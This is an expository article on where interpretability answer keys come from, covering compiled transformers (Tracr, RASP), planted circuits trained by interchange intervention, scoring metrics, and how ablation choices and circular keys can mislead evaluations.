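# Where ground truth in interpretability comes from, and how its origin can mislead

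## What it means to know the right explanation of a neural network

Interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network takes numbers that encode a sentence or an image and combines them with its weights (millions or billions of stored numbers) through a long series of arithmetic steps to produce a prediction. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights, adjusting them over many examples until the predictions are good. So the people who build a network know how they trained it and how well it performs, but usually not what steps it takes to reach an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field most concerned with those steps. It studies the network's activations, the intermediate numbers between input and output, and tries to describe the procedure the network carries out.

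Many methods now produce descriptions of how a neural network works. Judging these descriptions is harder, because the obvious test is to compare them with the correct one, and nobody has that for an ordinary trained network. The weights determine the network's behaviour exactly, but no human can read them. "It sorts spam from other mail" is easy to read but leaves out nearly everything. A useful explanation is simpler than the weights and more detailed than that summary. Suppose one method indicates that a spam filter relies on the words "free" and "winner", and another indicates that it relies on the number of links. Both explanations are clear and believable, but there is no known correct explanation to check them against.

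Researchers use the term ground truth for the explanation they treat as correct when they score a method. An answer key is the list of labels, connections or features that stands in for ground truth in a test. Interpretability researchers have long complained that they lack one. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by nearly thirty researchers, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) divide the work into taking a network apart, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions. In discussing validation, they write that confusing hypotheses with conclusions has "regrettably been commonplace". A thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still treats the matter as open. Since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the verdicts can vary from task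 to task.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from a dispute between two teams that studied how a network learns to combine the elements of a group. (The rotations of a square form a group: a quarter turn followed by a half turn makes a three-quarter turn.) Each team's explanation looked valid, but the two contradicted each other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the dispute and what followed. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm based on representation theory, which turns group elements into matrices. Stander and colleagues answered with one based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. Wu and colleagues then showed that both accounts were incomplete and gave a broader one that covers them. This was careful work on a toy task whose right outputs were never in doubt, and explaining a network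 that drafts legal advice will not be easier.

### Parts and tools

Single neurons usually make poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers use features instead. A feature is a property of the input or situation that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of many neurons. Some chat models, for example, have a direction for refusal, and pushing the activations along it makes the model decline requests. Barez and colleagues caution that finding a direction that steers refusal doesn't prove that refusal is represented only there.

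A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a task. In the textbook example, a language model should continue the string A B C A B with C. A small transformer (the type of network behind today's chatbots) does this with two attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. The first head records at every position which token came just before, so the position of C is marked "preceded by B". At the final B, the second head gives most weight to the position with that mark and raises the probability of the token there, which is C.

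A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a labelled property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. Sharkey and colleagues list this as one of the two main difficulties with probing. The other is that somebody has to think of the property first and supply the labels.

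Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labels. An SAE is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For a sentence about Paris, it might rewrite thousands of numbers as a few dozen entries, one of which is active mainly on French place names. The rewriting loses some information. When researchers put an SAE with 16 million entries inside GPT-4, the model's predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. There is also no complete list of GPT-4's features to check the 16 million entries against.

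The remaining tools work by changing the network and observing the effect. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. If the second head in the A B C A B circuit matters, ablating it makes the model worse at predicting C. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input while setting some activations to the values they take on another. For example, we might copy one component's activation from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the component carried something that distinguishes the two prompts. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this test can't detect what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

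With these tools, researchers test whether a circuit is necessary (the behaviour suffers without it) and sufficient (the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour). In practice, small circuits are rarely both, and according to Barez and colleagues, circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. A faithfulness score measures sufficiency by how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's output when everything outside it is ablated. Researchers can compute such scores without knowing the correct circuit, but Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that the scores can give the worse of two circuits the higher score.

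### Scoring a method against a key

When an answer key exists, scoring is simple arithmetic. For example, a network might have ten connections but use only four of them, and a method might return five connections, three of which are correct.

Precision is the share of returned connections that are correct, here 3/5, or 0.6. Recall is the share of truly used connections that the method found, here 3/4, or 0.75. A method can score well on precision alone by returning only its safest guess, or on recall alone by returning all ten connections, so researchers often combine the two as F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here that gives 0.9/1.35, or about 0.67. Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute because it gives too much credit for leaving connections out. The method classifies seven of the ten connections correctly, but a method that returned nothing would get six,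 and in a real network with thousands of connections and a small circuit, returning nothing would give very high accuracy.

Many methods give each connection a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose a cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't need one. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen used connection scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing achieves. Four used and six unused connections make 24 pairs. If the ranking from the top is used, used, unused, used, unused, used, and then the last four unused ones, the used connection scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, and AUROC is 0.875. If the fourth used connection then drops from sixth place to last, the top five stay the same, so precision and recall with a cut-off after fifth place don't change, but AUROC falls to 17/24,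 about 0.71.

Even when the right explanation is known, a measure that compares other explanations with it can miss errors in the amounts they assign to each input. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) gives the example of a model that adds two inputs with weights 0.7 and 0.3, so the right explanation is (0.7, 0.3). A measure that checks only whether the inputs are in the right order of importance gives a full score to that explanation, but also to (0.99, 0.01). Both would still get a full score if the model's weights changed to 0.51 and 0.49, although the right explanation would then be (0.51, 0.49).

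Medicine uses the same measures (recall is called sensitivity) and has long had the same difficulty. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* explains that researchers compute these measures by comparing a new test with the best test currently available for the condition, which is not the same as comparing it with the disease. The key for the ten connections can also be wrong. If the person who made it overlooked one connection that the network really uses, and that connection was among the method's two "errors", then the true precision is 0.8, but a reader could not tell this from the reported 0.6.

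### Intention, data and computation

People use "ground truth" to mean three different things: what the designer intended the network to do, what is true of the data, and what the network computes. Only the third is the target of mechanistic interpretability, and it is the hardest to determine.

A correct description of a task can be a wrong explanation of how a network performs it, even when every output is correct. Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the data contain only sums, not a method. A small transformer that learned the task used a Fourier transform, a method built on waves, which Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood only in retrospect. An answer key that listed "add, then wrap around" as the network's method would have been wrong, although it describes the task correctly.

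Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give the clearest treatment of the gap between data and network in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They used health records of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and deliberately left out body mass index (BMI). They then explained the model with Shapley values, a tool from game theory that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Interventional Shapley values break the correlations between inputs. In a linear model, they give each input its weight times its distance from the average, β(x − μ), so BMI, which has no weight, gets no credit. Observational Shapley values keep the correlations, and they gave BMI part of the credit because it is correlated with waist size and the other inputs.

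Chen and colleagues say that whether this is a mistake depends on the question being asked. Someone refused a loan wants to know about the bank's model. In their loan experiment, changing the inputs that the interventional variant ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default far more than changing those the observational variant ranked highest. A biologist cares about the genes and hardly at all about the model. To test that case, they took real gene measurements, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a type of model that keeps only a few inputs from each correlated group. The observational variant recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional variant did.

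The gene result shows a problem that can also arise outside genetics. Suppose someone used those 40 genes as an answer key for methods that explain models. The key would be accurate about how the data arose, but the method less faithful to the model would score higher, because a faithful explanation has to leave out a gene that matters if the model doesn't use it.

Something similar may be happening with circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether published circuits and circuit-finding methods account for the mistakes that models naturally make, and found that they mostly don't. The circuits kept most of the correct behaviour but lost much of the incorrect behaviour. A circuit that reproduces a model's correct answers but not its errors may describe the task rather than the model.

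Designers' intentions are easier to write down but no safer as ground truth. *Pando* (2026) trains models to follow a known decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and describes the result as exact *behavioural* ground truth. "Behavioural" is accurate because the tree gives the rule behind the answers, but the network may not go through the questions in order. Two networks can give the same outputs by different internal routes. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) similarly treats its ground truth as a property of the task. Its benchmark uses synthetic proofs for the proof checker Lean, with a known breakdown into single steps. The paper uses this breakdown to make sure that differences between circuits come from how researchers extracted and compared them, not from accidental changes in the problems.

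Barez and colleagues leave open whether mechanistic explanations have any objective ground truth at all. One can describe the same computation as information moving between attention heads or as operations on matrices, and the choice depends partly on what the researcher wants to know. Explanations can still be scored, because researchers can fix the answer key's level of description in advance, and a claim at that level can be false. But a method may fail the test because it gives an explanation at a different level from the key.

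### Faithful and plausible

Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes this from faithfulness, or how accurately the explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg warn of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached that prediction.

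Explanations can also help people work better without being correct. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would describe nothing in the model. Real methods can have a similar problem. A common way to interpret a direction in a network's activations is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for a theme. Sharkey and colleagues report that this often yields a plausible theme even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

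Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement, including human-made labels, should stay out of faithfulness tests. They argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation wouldn't need one. This is a good argument, with one large exception for networks built or trained so that people would know what goes on inside them. Most answer keys depend on such networks. Even then, any explanation shorter than the network leaves something out, so the reasonable question is how faithful the explanation is, and for which inputs.

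### Circularity

An answer key can also fail by being circular, which means that its makers produced or checked it with the same assumptions or tools as the methods it scores. If researchers use ablation to decide which connections belong in a key, and then test an ablation-based method against it, a high score may only mean that the two uses of ablation agree.

The closest equivalent in medicine is incorporation bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a study overestimates a test's accuracy when the test forms part of the reference standard. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the "correct" labels came from people reading the same image as the AI, or their origin could not be established.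 One commercial product found 92.3% of lesions when judged against same-image readings, but only 47.9% when judged against 3D scans that specialists read without seeing the AI's results.

The 3D scan isn't perfect either; in one study of cadavers it detected 89% of the disease that tissue samples confirmed. A key can be independent or accurate without being both. When comparing methods, the most important question is whether the key's errors favour one of them. In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference badly distorted the difference in sensitivity between two tests only when one test strongly shared the reference's errors and the other did not.

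Who made an answer key, and how they produced and checked it, deserves as much attention as the scores. Researchers get these keys in five main ways. They compile a written program into a transformer's weights, as the tool Tracr does; train a network to contain a chosen circuit; construct data around a known rule; take labels from game positions, as with Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello moves; or ask people.

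| Source of the key | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled programs | The weights carry out the written program | Methods behave on compiled weights as they do on learned ones |
| Planted circuits | Training pushed the network towards the chosen circuit | The network uses that circuit and no side route |
| Constructed data | The rule behind the labels is exact | A network that gets the labels right follows the rule |
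| Game positions | Every position has a correct label | The network represents the board, and in the same terms as the labels |
| Human labels | The key records what people consider relevant | The network relies on what people would rely on |

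## Compiling a written program into a transformer

The most direct way to know what a network does is to write the program first and calculate all the weights from it, without training. Researchers call the result a compiled transformer. If a method's explanation of a trained network looks wrong, either the method or the person judging it may be at fault. With a compiled transformer, researchers can check the explanation against the program.

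Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) introduced Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into a transformer. They compare interpretability research without such transformers to inventing a microscope lens and never pointing it at a familiar shape. Each compiled transformer comes with a record of which components matter and where each variable is stored, so researchers can use it to test both probes and circuit-finding methods.

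Networks with hand-set weights can also reveal a specific fault in an interpretability method. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) present ACDC, a method that works backwards from the output, ablating one connection at a time and discarding it if the output barely changes. They tried it on a tiny transformer in which two attention heads feed an OR gate, whose output is 1 if either input is 1. Both heads output 1. Ablating the first head changed nothing because the second was still on, so ACDC discarded the first and then had to keep the second. It found only one of the two inputs, and adjusting its threshold would not have helped. The error was detectable because the weights were set by hand, whereas nobody would have known that a head was missing from the result for a trained network.

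### A language for transformers

The programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). They designed it so that people could write only programs that a transformer can carry out. Every variable is a sequence as long as the input. For the input "hello", the built-in variable `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o, and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

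Elementwise functions work on each position separately, so 3 × indices gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. They correspond to a transformer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which also process each position separately.

Two operations, select and aggregate, move information between positions. Select compares every position with every other and returns a grid of true and false values. Aggregate then averages a variable over the positions marked true in each row. If the values are 10, 20 and 30 and only the first two are marked true in a row, the result for that row is 15. A select followed by an aggregate corresponds to one attention head. To reverse a word, a program selects for each position the one at the opposite end and aggregates the tokens. Another operation, selector_width, counts the true values in each row. Applied to a grid that matches identical letters, it gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 for "hello".

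Weiss and colleagues used RASP to work out how many layers and heads a task needs, but they did not calculate the actual weights. Tracr calculates them by first tracing the program into a graph of operations and working out which values each variable can take. It then turns every elementwise function into an MLP and every select-aggregate pair into an attention head, arranges these in layers so that each runs only after its inputs are ready, and fills in the weight matrices.

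The components pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Tracr reserves a separate, labeled part of this list for each variable, so different variables occupy orthogonal subspaces. A variable with a few possible values gets one slot per value, with a 1 in the slot for its current value. A numerical variable gets a single slot. These labels and the wiring between components are the ground truth.

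### One program, step by step

The standard example is frac_prevs, which computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

"So far" includes the current token, because the comparison is ≤, not <. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 slots. Twelve hold the input (token, position, and a constant), one holds is_x, and one holds frac_prevs. On the input x, a, c, x, with the start marker that Tracr puts before every input, the computation runs as follows.

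| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP writes is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second attention layer averages is_x over | x | x, a | x, a, c | x, a, c, x |
| Second attention layer writes frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The attention head has to compute this average using softmax, which turns its scores into weights but can't give any position a weight of exactly zero. Tracr works around this by using very large scores. By default, a selected position scores 100, the start marker 50 and any other position 0. Softmax weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the start marker gets about 10⁻²² of the weight of a selected token. At c, the three selected tokens therefore get almost exactly a third of the weight each. The start marker matters only when a program selects nothing, because the weight then has to go somewhere harmless.

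Tracr's models alternate attention and MLP layers and always begin with attention, so this one has four layers although the program needs only two. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing.

### Who writes the programs, and who checks them

A benchmark needs more than one example, but RASP programs are awkward to write. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried using language models to write them. They collected 121 small algorithms and asked a version of GPT-4 for a RASP program for each. Of these programs, 49 passed automatic and manual checks, and they wrote the other 72 by hand. Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, though the longest uses 43. The largest compiled model has 2.7 million weights.

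Thurnherr and Scheurer then kept 20 programs as examples for the prompt and tested several models on the remaining 101. GPT-4-turbo solved 57 of them, with five attempts at each. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so the difficulty was in writing RASP rather than in the algorithms. They attributed the gap to the scarcity of RASP in training data and expected the gap to close.

Each program had to compile and run, agree with a handwritten Python function on 1,000 random inputs, pass Tracr's own validator, and convert successfully into weights. The finished transformer then had to agree with the program on the same 1,000 inputs. The validator is needed because Tracr doesn't convert every program faithfully, so even models called "correct by construction" need some testing. A program that solves its task in a strange way doesn't make the answer key wrong, because the key records what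 the program does rather than what it is titled.

Testing on a thousand inputs can still miss a rare error. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) presents the first automatic method for verifying programs in C-RASP, a variant of RASP, which could eventually replace sampling with proof. Other tools guarantee correctness through the way they construct the network. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) converts the description of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, into the weights of a transformer or a recurrent network. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model reads a specification in plain language and writes Python code that builds the weights. The resulting networks have certificates that hold for the rounded arithmetic the computer actually uses.

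By late 2026, language models could write a network's weights without a compiler. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated an MIT experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, in one reply and without running code. The replication's three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original.

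The ground truth here is Astra's plan for the network, so someone has to check that the weights follow it. Goworek and colleagues gave the MIT experiment's network to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and asked each to translate it into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both also described the same mechanism as Astra's original notes, in which two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there.

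The two models also translated networks that scored only 14 and 1, and reproduced their play exactly, including mistakes that knowledge of Breakout wouldn't supply. This helps answer the concerns that having Astra read its own network is circular and that a model that knows Breakout might simply write a good program for it.

This could give researchers test cases far more varied than sorting and counting, but only for tasks that someone can write a program for. Nobody can write down the rules for recognising handwritten digits, a task closer than sorting a list to what people want interpretability for. When asked for a network that recognises digits, Astra produced ones that averaged 50% accuracy, while a trained network of the same shape reached 96.7%. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading, repairing and writing weights, likewise finds that models can write working networks from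 scratch but lack the precision for small repairs.

### Weights that are too tidy

The main objection to compiled networks concerns their weights. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most of a Tracr model's weights and activations are zero, that no two features share directions, and that the task uses only a small part of the network. They used KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to compare the weights of two networks with those of a model trained normally on the frac_prevs task. The divergence was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for a network they had trained to contain the same circuit.

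A method can then succeed for the wrong reason. In frac_prevs, a method that simply listed every layer with any non-zero weights would name the first MLP and the second attention layer, and get a perfect score. It would be useless on a trained network, where practically every weight is non-zero. Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC tended to score higher on Tracr models than on their more realistic versions of the same circuits. Weights written by language models can have the same problem. The Breakout network has only 815 non-zero weights, some as large as 1,000, whereas a network trained on the game uses nearly all its weights and none reaches 9.

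Thurnherr and Scheurer accept that a method that works on compiled networks may fail on trained ones, but argue that a method that works on trained networks should also work on compiled ones. They reasonably conclude that TracrBench is suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues similarly call such tests a "minimum bar", but they also warn that some methods might rely on properties that only trained networks have, which weakens the argument. For example, a sparse autoencoder is meant to separate features that share directions. A Tracr model has no such features to separate, so it isn't obvious what a poor score there would mean.

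The architecture is also dated. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) lists assumptions behind Tracr that don't hold in modern language models, such as that nothing rescales the residual stream between layers. It instead compiles exact circuits directly into pretrained models, without further training. This puts a known circuit among ordinary learned weights, although the circuit is still artificial. *ALTA* (2024) has its own language and a newer compiler, but it too can reach only a small part of the space of possible weights.

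The programs are less artificial than the weights. When Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to reverse sequences, one of its two heads selected the opposite position, as their RASP program does. The other seemed to compute the sequence's length differently from the program. The network trained to sort used one layer fewer than the program, apparently by counting how often each token appeared, which was possible because the set of tokens was limited. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) does the reverse of Tracr, extracting programs from transformers trained by standard methods. It needed a new dialect of RASP that includes softmax, because the original language's all-or-nothing selection doesn't suit trained heads.

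### Compression

Lindner and colleagues anticipated part of the objection and tried to make their models less tidy by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. In the original model, a layer f changes the D-dimensional stream h to h + f(h). The compressed stream z has only d dimensions. A D × d matrix W translates between the two streams, so the same layer changes z to z + f(zWᵀ)W. Training adjusts only W, and it penalises both errors in the final output and differences between the original and compressed models after each layer.

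Compression could reduce the frac_prevs model from 14 dimensions to 6 with practically no loss of accuracy. With 8 dimensions, the variables that matter (is_x, frac_prevs and the slot for the token x) mostly kept a dimension each. The slots for a, b and c disappeared because the program never uses them, and the position slots shared directions. Features in trained networks are thought to share directions in much the same way, so compression addresses one of the complaints.

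It can't resolve the others. If a layer adds nothing, f is zero, and zero times W is still zero, so the idle attention layer in frac_prevs stays idle. The same heads and MLPs do the same jobs as before. Gupta and colleagues make this criticism. The method that lists non-zero layers would still get a perfect score.

Compressing a compiled model can also make its labels inaccurate, even though compression trains only one matrix. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's (1 would mean that they point the same way) stayed around 0.8. The original stores each token's target position as a choice among slots, while the compressed model seems to have switched to a single number. The connections between components were intact, but the labels for that variable were wrong, and Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that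 the labels no longer give the exact ground truth. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) relies much more on training, which it uses to transfer compiled algorithms into a pretrained language model.

### Whether a compiled network has one right circuit

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows that the list of connections in a Tracr model's circuit depends on how one ablates, even though the program is known and the weights are exactly as Tracr wrote them.

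Their example is again frac_prevs, and the disputed connection runs directly from the input to the working attention head. The head gets is_x from the MLP and needs only the positions from the input, which it uses to identify earlier tokens. Zero ablation replaces the values the connection carries with zeros, so the head can't distinguish positions. On x, a, c, x, it would spread its weight evenly over all five places, including the start marker, and return 2/5 everywhere. By this test, the connection belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation instead uses the values from another input, such as c, x, x, a. The tokens differ but the positions are the same, so the head's output doesn't change and the test excludes the connection from the circuit.

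Conmy and colleagues had used the larger circuit as ground truth, with 10 connections for frac_prevs and 15 for a program that reverses lists. They compared its connections with those found by ACDC, Subnetwork Probing (which learns which components it can switch off), and Head Importance Scoring (which estimates the effect of ablation from gradients). All three methods use or approximate resample ablation, and none fully recovered the ground truth. Miller and colleagues adapted the last two to judge individual connections, and changed the ground truth to the connections needed under resample ablation. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

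Conmy and colleagues had already run into the problem in their experiments. ACDC missed every part of the circuit that depended only on position until they randomised the position information in the replacement inputs. With zero ablation, ACDC recovered their keys in full.

Neither answer key misdescribes the weights. According to Miller and colleagues, the choice between them depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task. The program doesn't determine that, since it uses positions either way. Compiling determines the computation, but someone still has to choose an ablation and a set of replacement inputs to turn that computation into a list of connections. A method that makes a different choice will score lower without having made a mistake about the network.

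The OR gate raises a similar question even when the ablation stays the same. Its key lists both heads because both feed the gate. But either head alone is enough to produce the output, so the one-head circuit ACDC finds is sufficient, and smaller than the one in the key.

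## Training a chosen circuit into a network

Researchers can also train a network to use a known algorithm. They choose a circuit, decide which component should carry out each step, and train the network until it computes its answers that way. The result is a planted circuit. Because the weights come from training, they are less tidy than compiled weights, but the researchers still know the algorithm.

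Planting can also handle tasks that nobody can compile, such as recognising handwritten digits. Training doesn't need a written rule for each step, only the step's correct value for each example, which a labelled dataset supplies. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) used puzzles made of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer: the top-right if it is 0 to 3, the bottom-left if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right if it is 7 to 9. Their circuit reads the four digits separately, then uses the top-left one to select the answer. The resulting ground truth covers where the network stores each digit, but not how it recognises one.

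### Interchange intervention training

Geiger and colleagues turned the interchange intervention from a test into a training method. The method needs a program, a network, and an alignment, which lists the network components that should hold each of the program's variables. Each training step uses two inputs, a base and a source. The program runs on the base, but with one variable set to the value it has when the program runs on the source. The network also runs on the base, with the components aligned to that variable set to the values they have when the network runs on the source. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to the program's.

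Let H be the program, N the network, V a variable and Π(V) the components aligned with it. H(b; V ← s) is the program's output on base b when V has its value from source s. The loss, summed over pairs of inputs, is

```
interchange loss = Σ Loss( H(b; V ← s), N(b; Π(V) ← s) )
```

where Loss is any standard measure of error. If the sum over all pairs is zero, every swap of V has the same effect in the program and in the network. Geiger and colleagues prove this and call the relation causal abstraction. They don't expect the loss to reach zero in practice, so they report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree.

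Their smallest example is a network that decides whether inputs a and b are both 1. One hidden unit computes 0.45a + 0.05b, another computes 0.05a + 0.5b, and the output is "true" if their sum exceeds 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right. In the chosen circuit, the first unit should hold a and the second should hold b. If the base input is a = 0, b = 1 and the first unit's value is copied from the source input a = 1, b = 0, the chosen circuit has two 1s and returns "true". The network instead computes 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and returns "false", because both units are missing the small contribution they normally get from the other input.

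Six of the 32 possible swaps failed like this, so interchange accuracy was 81.25% even though the behaviour was perfect. One training update raised the two large weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and lowered the threshold to about 0.95, after which all 32 swaps succeeded.

Geiger and colleagues trained a circuit into a network to make it generalise better. They left some digits out of some grid positions during training. An ordinary network then scored 0% on puzzles with the missing combinations, and theirs scored 93.93%. But a planted circuit may be present only for the kinds of input used to plant it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it as ground truth. They trained one variant without swaps between different grid positions, such as copying the top-left digit's activations to the bottom right. That network passed 99.47% of interchange checks on the training data but only 16.88%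 on the missing combinations.

### Components outside the circuit

The interchange loss swaps only components that are aligned with a variable. Gupta and colleagues show why this is not enough, using a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three components, only one of them in the circuit. Suppose that this component computes 3x + 2, while one spare component adds x and the other subtracts it. For x = 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. Copying the circuit component from a run with x = 5 gives 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, which also matches the program, so the network passes every check. But copying the first spare component from that run changes the output to 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. A method that reported the spare components as important would be right about the network but would lose points because the answer key leaves them out.

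Their remedy, strict interchange intervention training, adds a loss for the spare components. Let U be a component with no variable aligned to it, and y(b) the correct output for the base:

```
strictness loss = Σ Loss( y(b), N(b; U ← s) )
```

Replacing a spare component's output with its output on another input should not change the network's output, so the strictness loss penalizes any change. A third, ordinary loss trains the network to give the right outputs without interventions. A spare component can still add the same nonzero amount on every input without raising the strictness loss, because the swap then replaces a value with an identical one.

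### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used strict training to build InterpBench, a benchmark of 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 start from a program compiled with Tracr. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The remaining transformer does indirect object identification (IOI), completing a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Its circuit is a simplified version of one that other researchers had found by hand in the language model GPT-2 small. The main evaluation uses 16 of the program-based models, whose tasks include removing repeated words, spotting spam by its keywords, and the frac_prevs task from the previous section. It also uses the IOI model for some checks.

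The compiled transformer serves as the program. The new network has the same layers but up to four attention heads in each, where the compiled one usually has one or two, so some heads are spare. Each compiled head is aligned with a random head in the same layer. Training took between one and eight hours on one graphics card, and for the 16 main models it continued until the network passed 100% of both kinds of swap on a separate set of validation inputs. *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports that the code checked only one aligned component per batch of these inputs, so the test was less thorough than the 100% figure suggests.

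To test whether the circuits were in place, Gupta and colleagues measured how often the output changed when they replaced one component's activation with its activation from another input. In 11 of the 16 program-based models, replacing the activation of any circuit component changed the output every time. For components outside the circuits, the output changed at most 9% of the time, and for most of them it never changed. When they trained the same networks without the strictness loss, several components outside the circuits had large effects, so the strictness loss is needed.

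In the task that copies its input, one of the circuit's components had an effect that rounds to zero. A method that left this component out would still lose credit.

Geng and colleagues later ran ten of the larger circuits with everything else in the network replaced by activations from other inputs. The circuits gave the full network's answer 97.33% to 100% of the time, but only after the researchers adjusted the answer key. Strict training constrains whole components, while the benchmark scores the connections between them, so keeping only the listed connections could lose contributions that keeping whole components preserved. The researchers therefore kept every outgoing connection of each circuit component, and used only circuits that passed a check on this conversion from components to connections.

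### Other ways of removing a component

All of this evidence comes from swaps between inputs, which were also part of the networks' training. Gupta and colleagues also tried replacing a spare component's activation with its average, which had almost no effect, and with zero, which sometimes had one. The table shows how often the output changed in four of the tasks, from the least to the most influential component.

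| Task | Circuit, swapped | Outside, swapped | Circuit, zeroed | Outside, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far (frac_prevs) | 100% | 0–9% | 72–97% | 0–43% |
| Share of opening minus closing brackets | 71–99% | 0% | 82–98% | 0–100% |
| Spam detection | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0–10% |
| Sentiment of emojis | 100% | 0% | 29% | 0% |

In the bracket task, zeroing the median spare component changed 75% of outputs. In the spam task, the answer key looks reversed, because zeroing the circuit had no effect, while zeroing one of the spare components changed a tenth of the outputs.

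Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may be "not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The strictness loss allows spare components to output constants, which are a likely cause of the large effects seen when some of them are zeroed. Zeroing a component removes its constant, which later layers may depend on, while replacing its output with the average keeps it. Consistent with this, most of the spare components with large effects varied little from input to input. A few remain unexplained, including an MLP in a task that counts words by length. The program doesn't determine whether a constant belongs in a circuit, a question much like the one about position information in frac_prevs.

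Mean-ablating everything outside the frac_prevs circuit left almost no outputs within 0.05 of their original values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 29% were within 0.1 and 84% within 0.25. Constants can't explain these changes, because mean ablation preserves constants. In the classification tasks, accuracy after the same ablation ranged from 63% to 100%.

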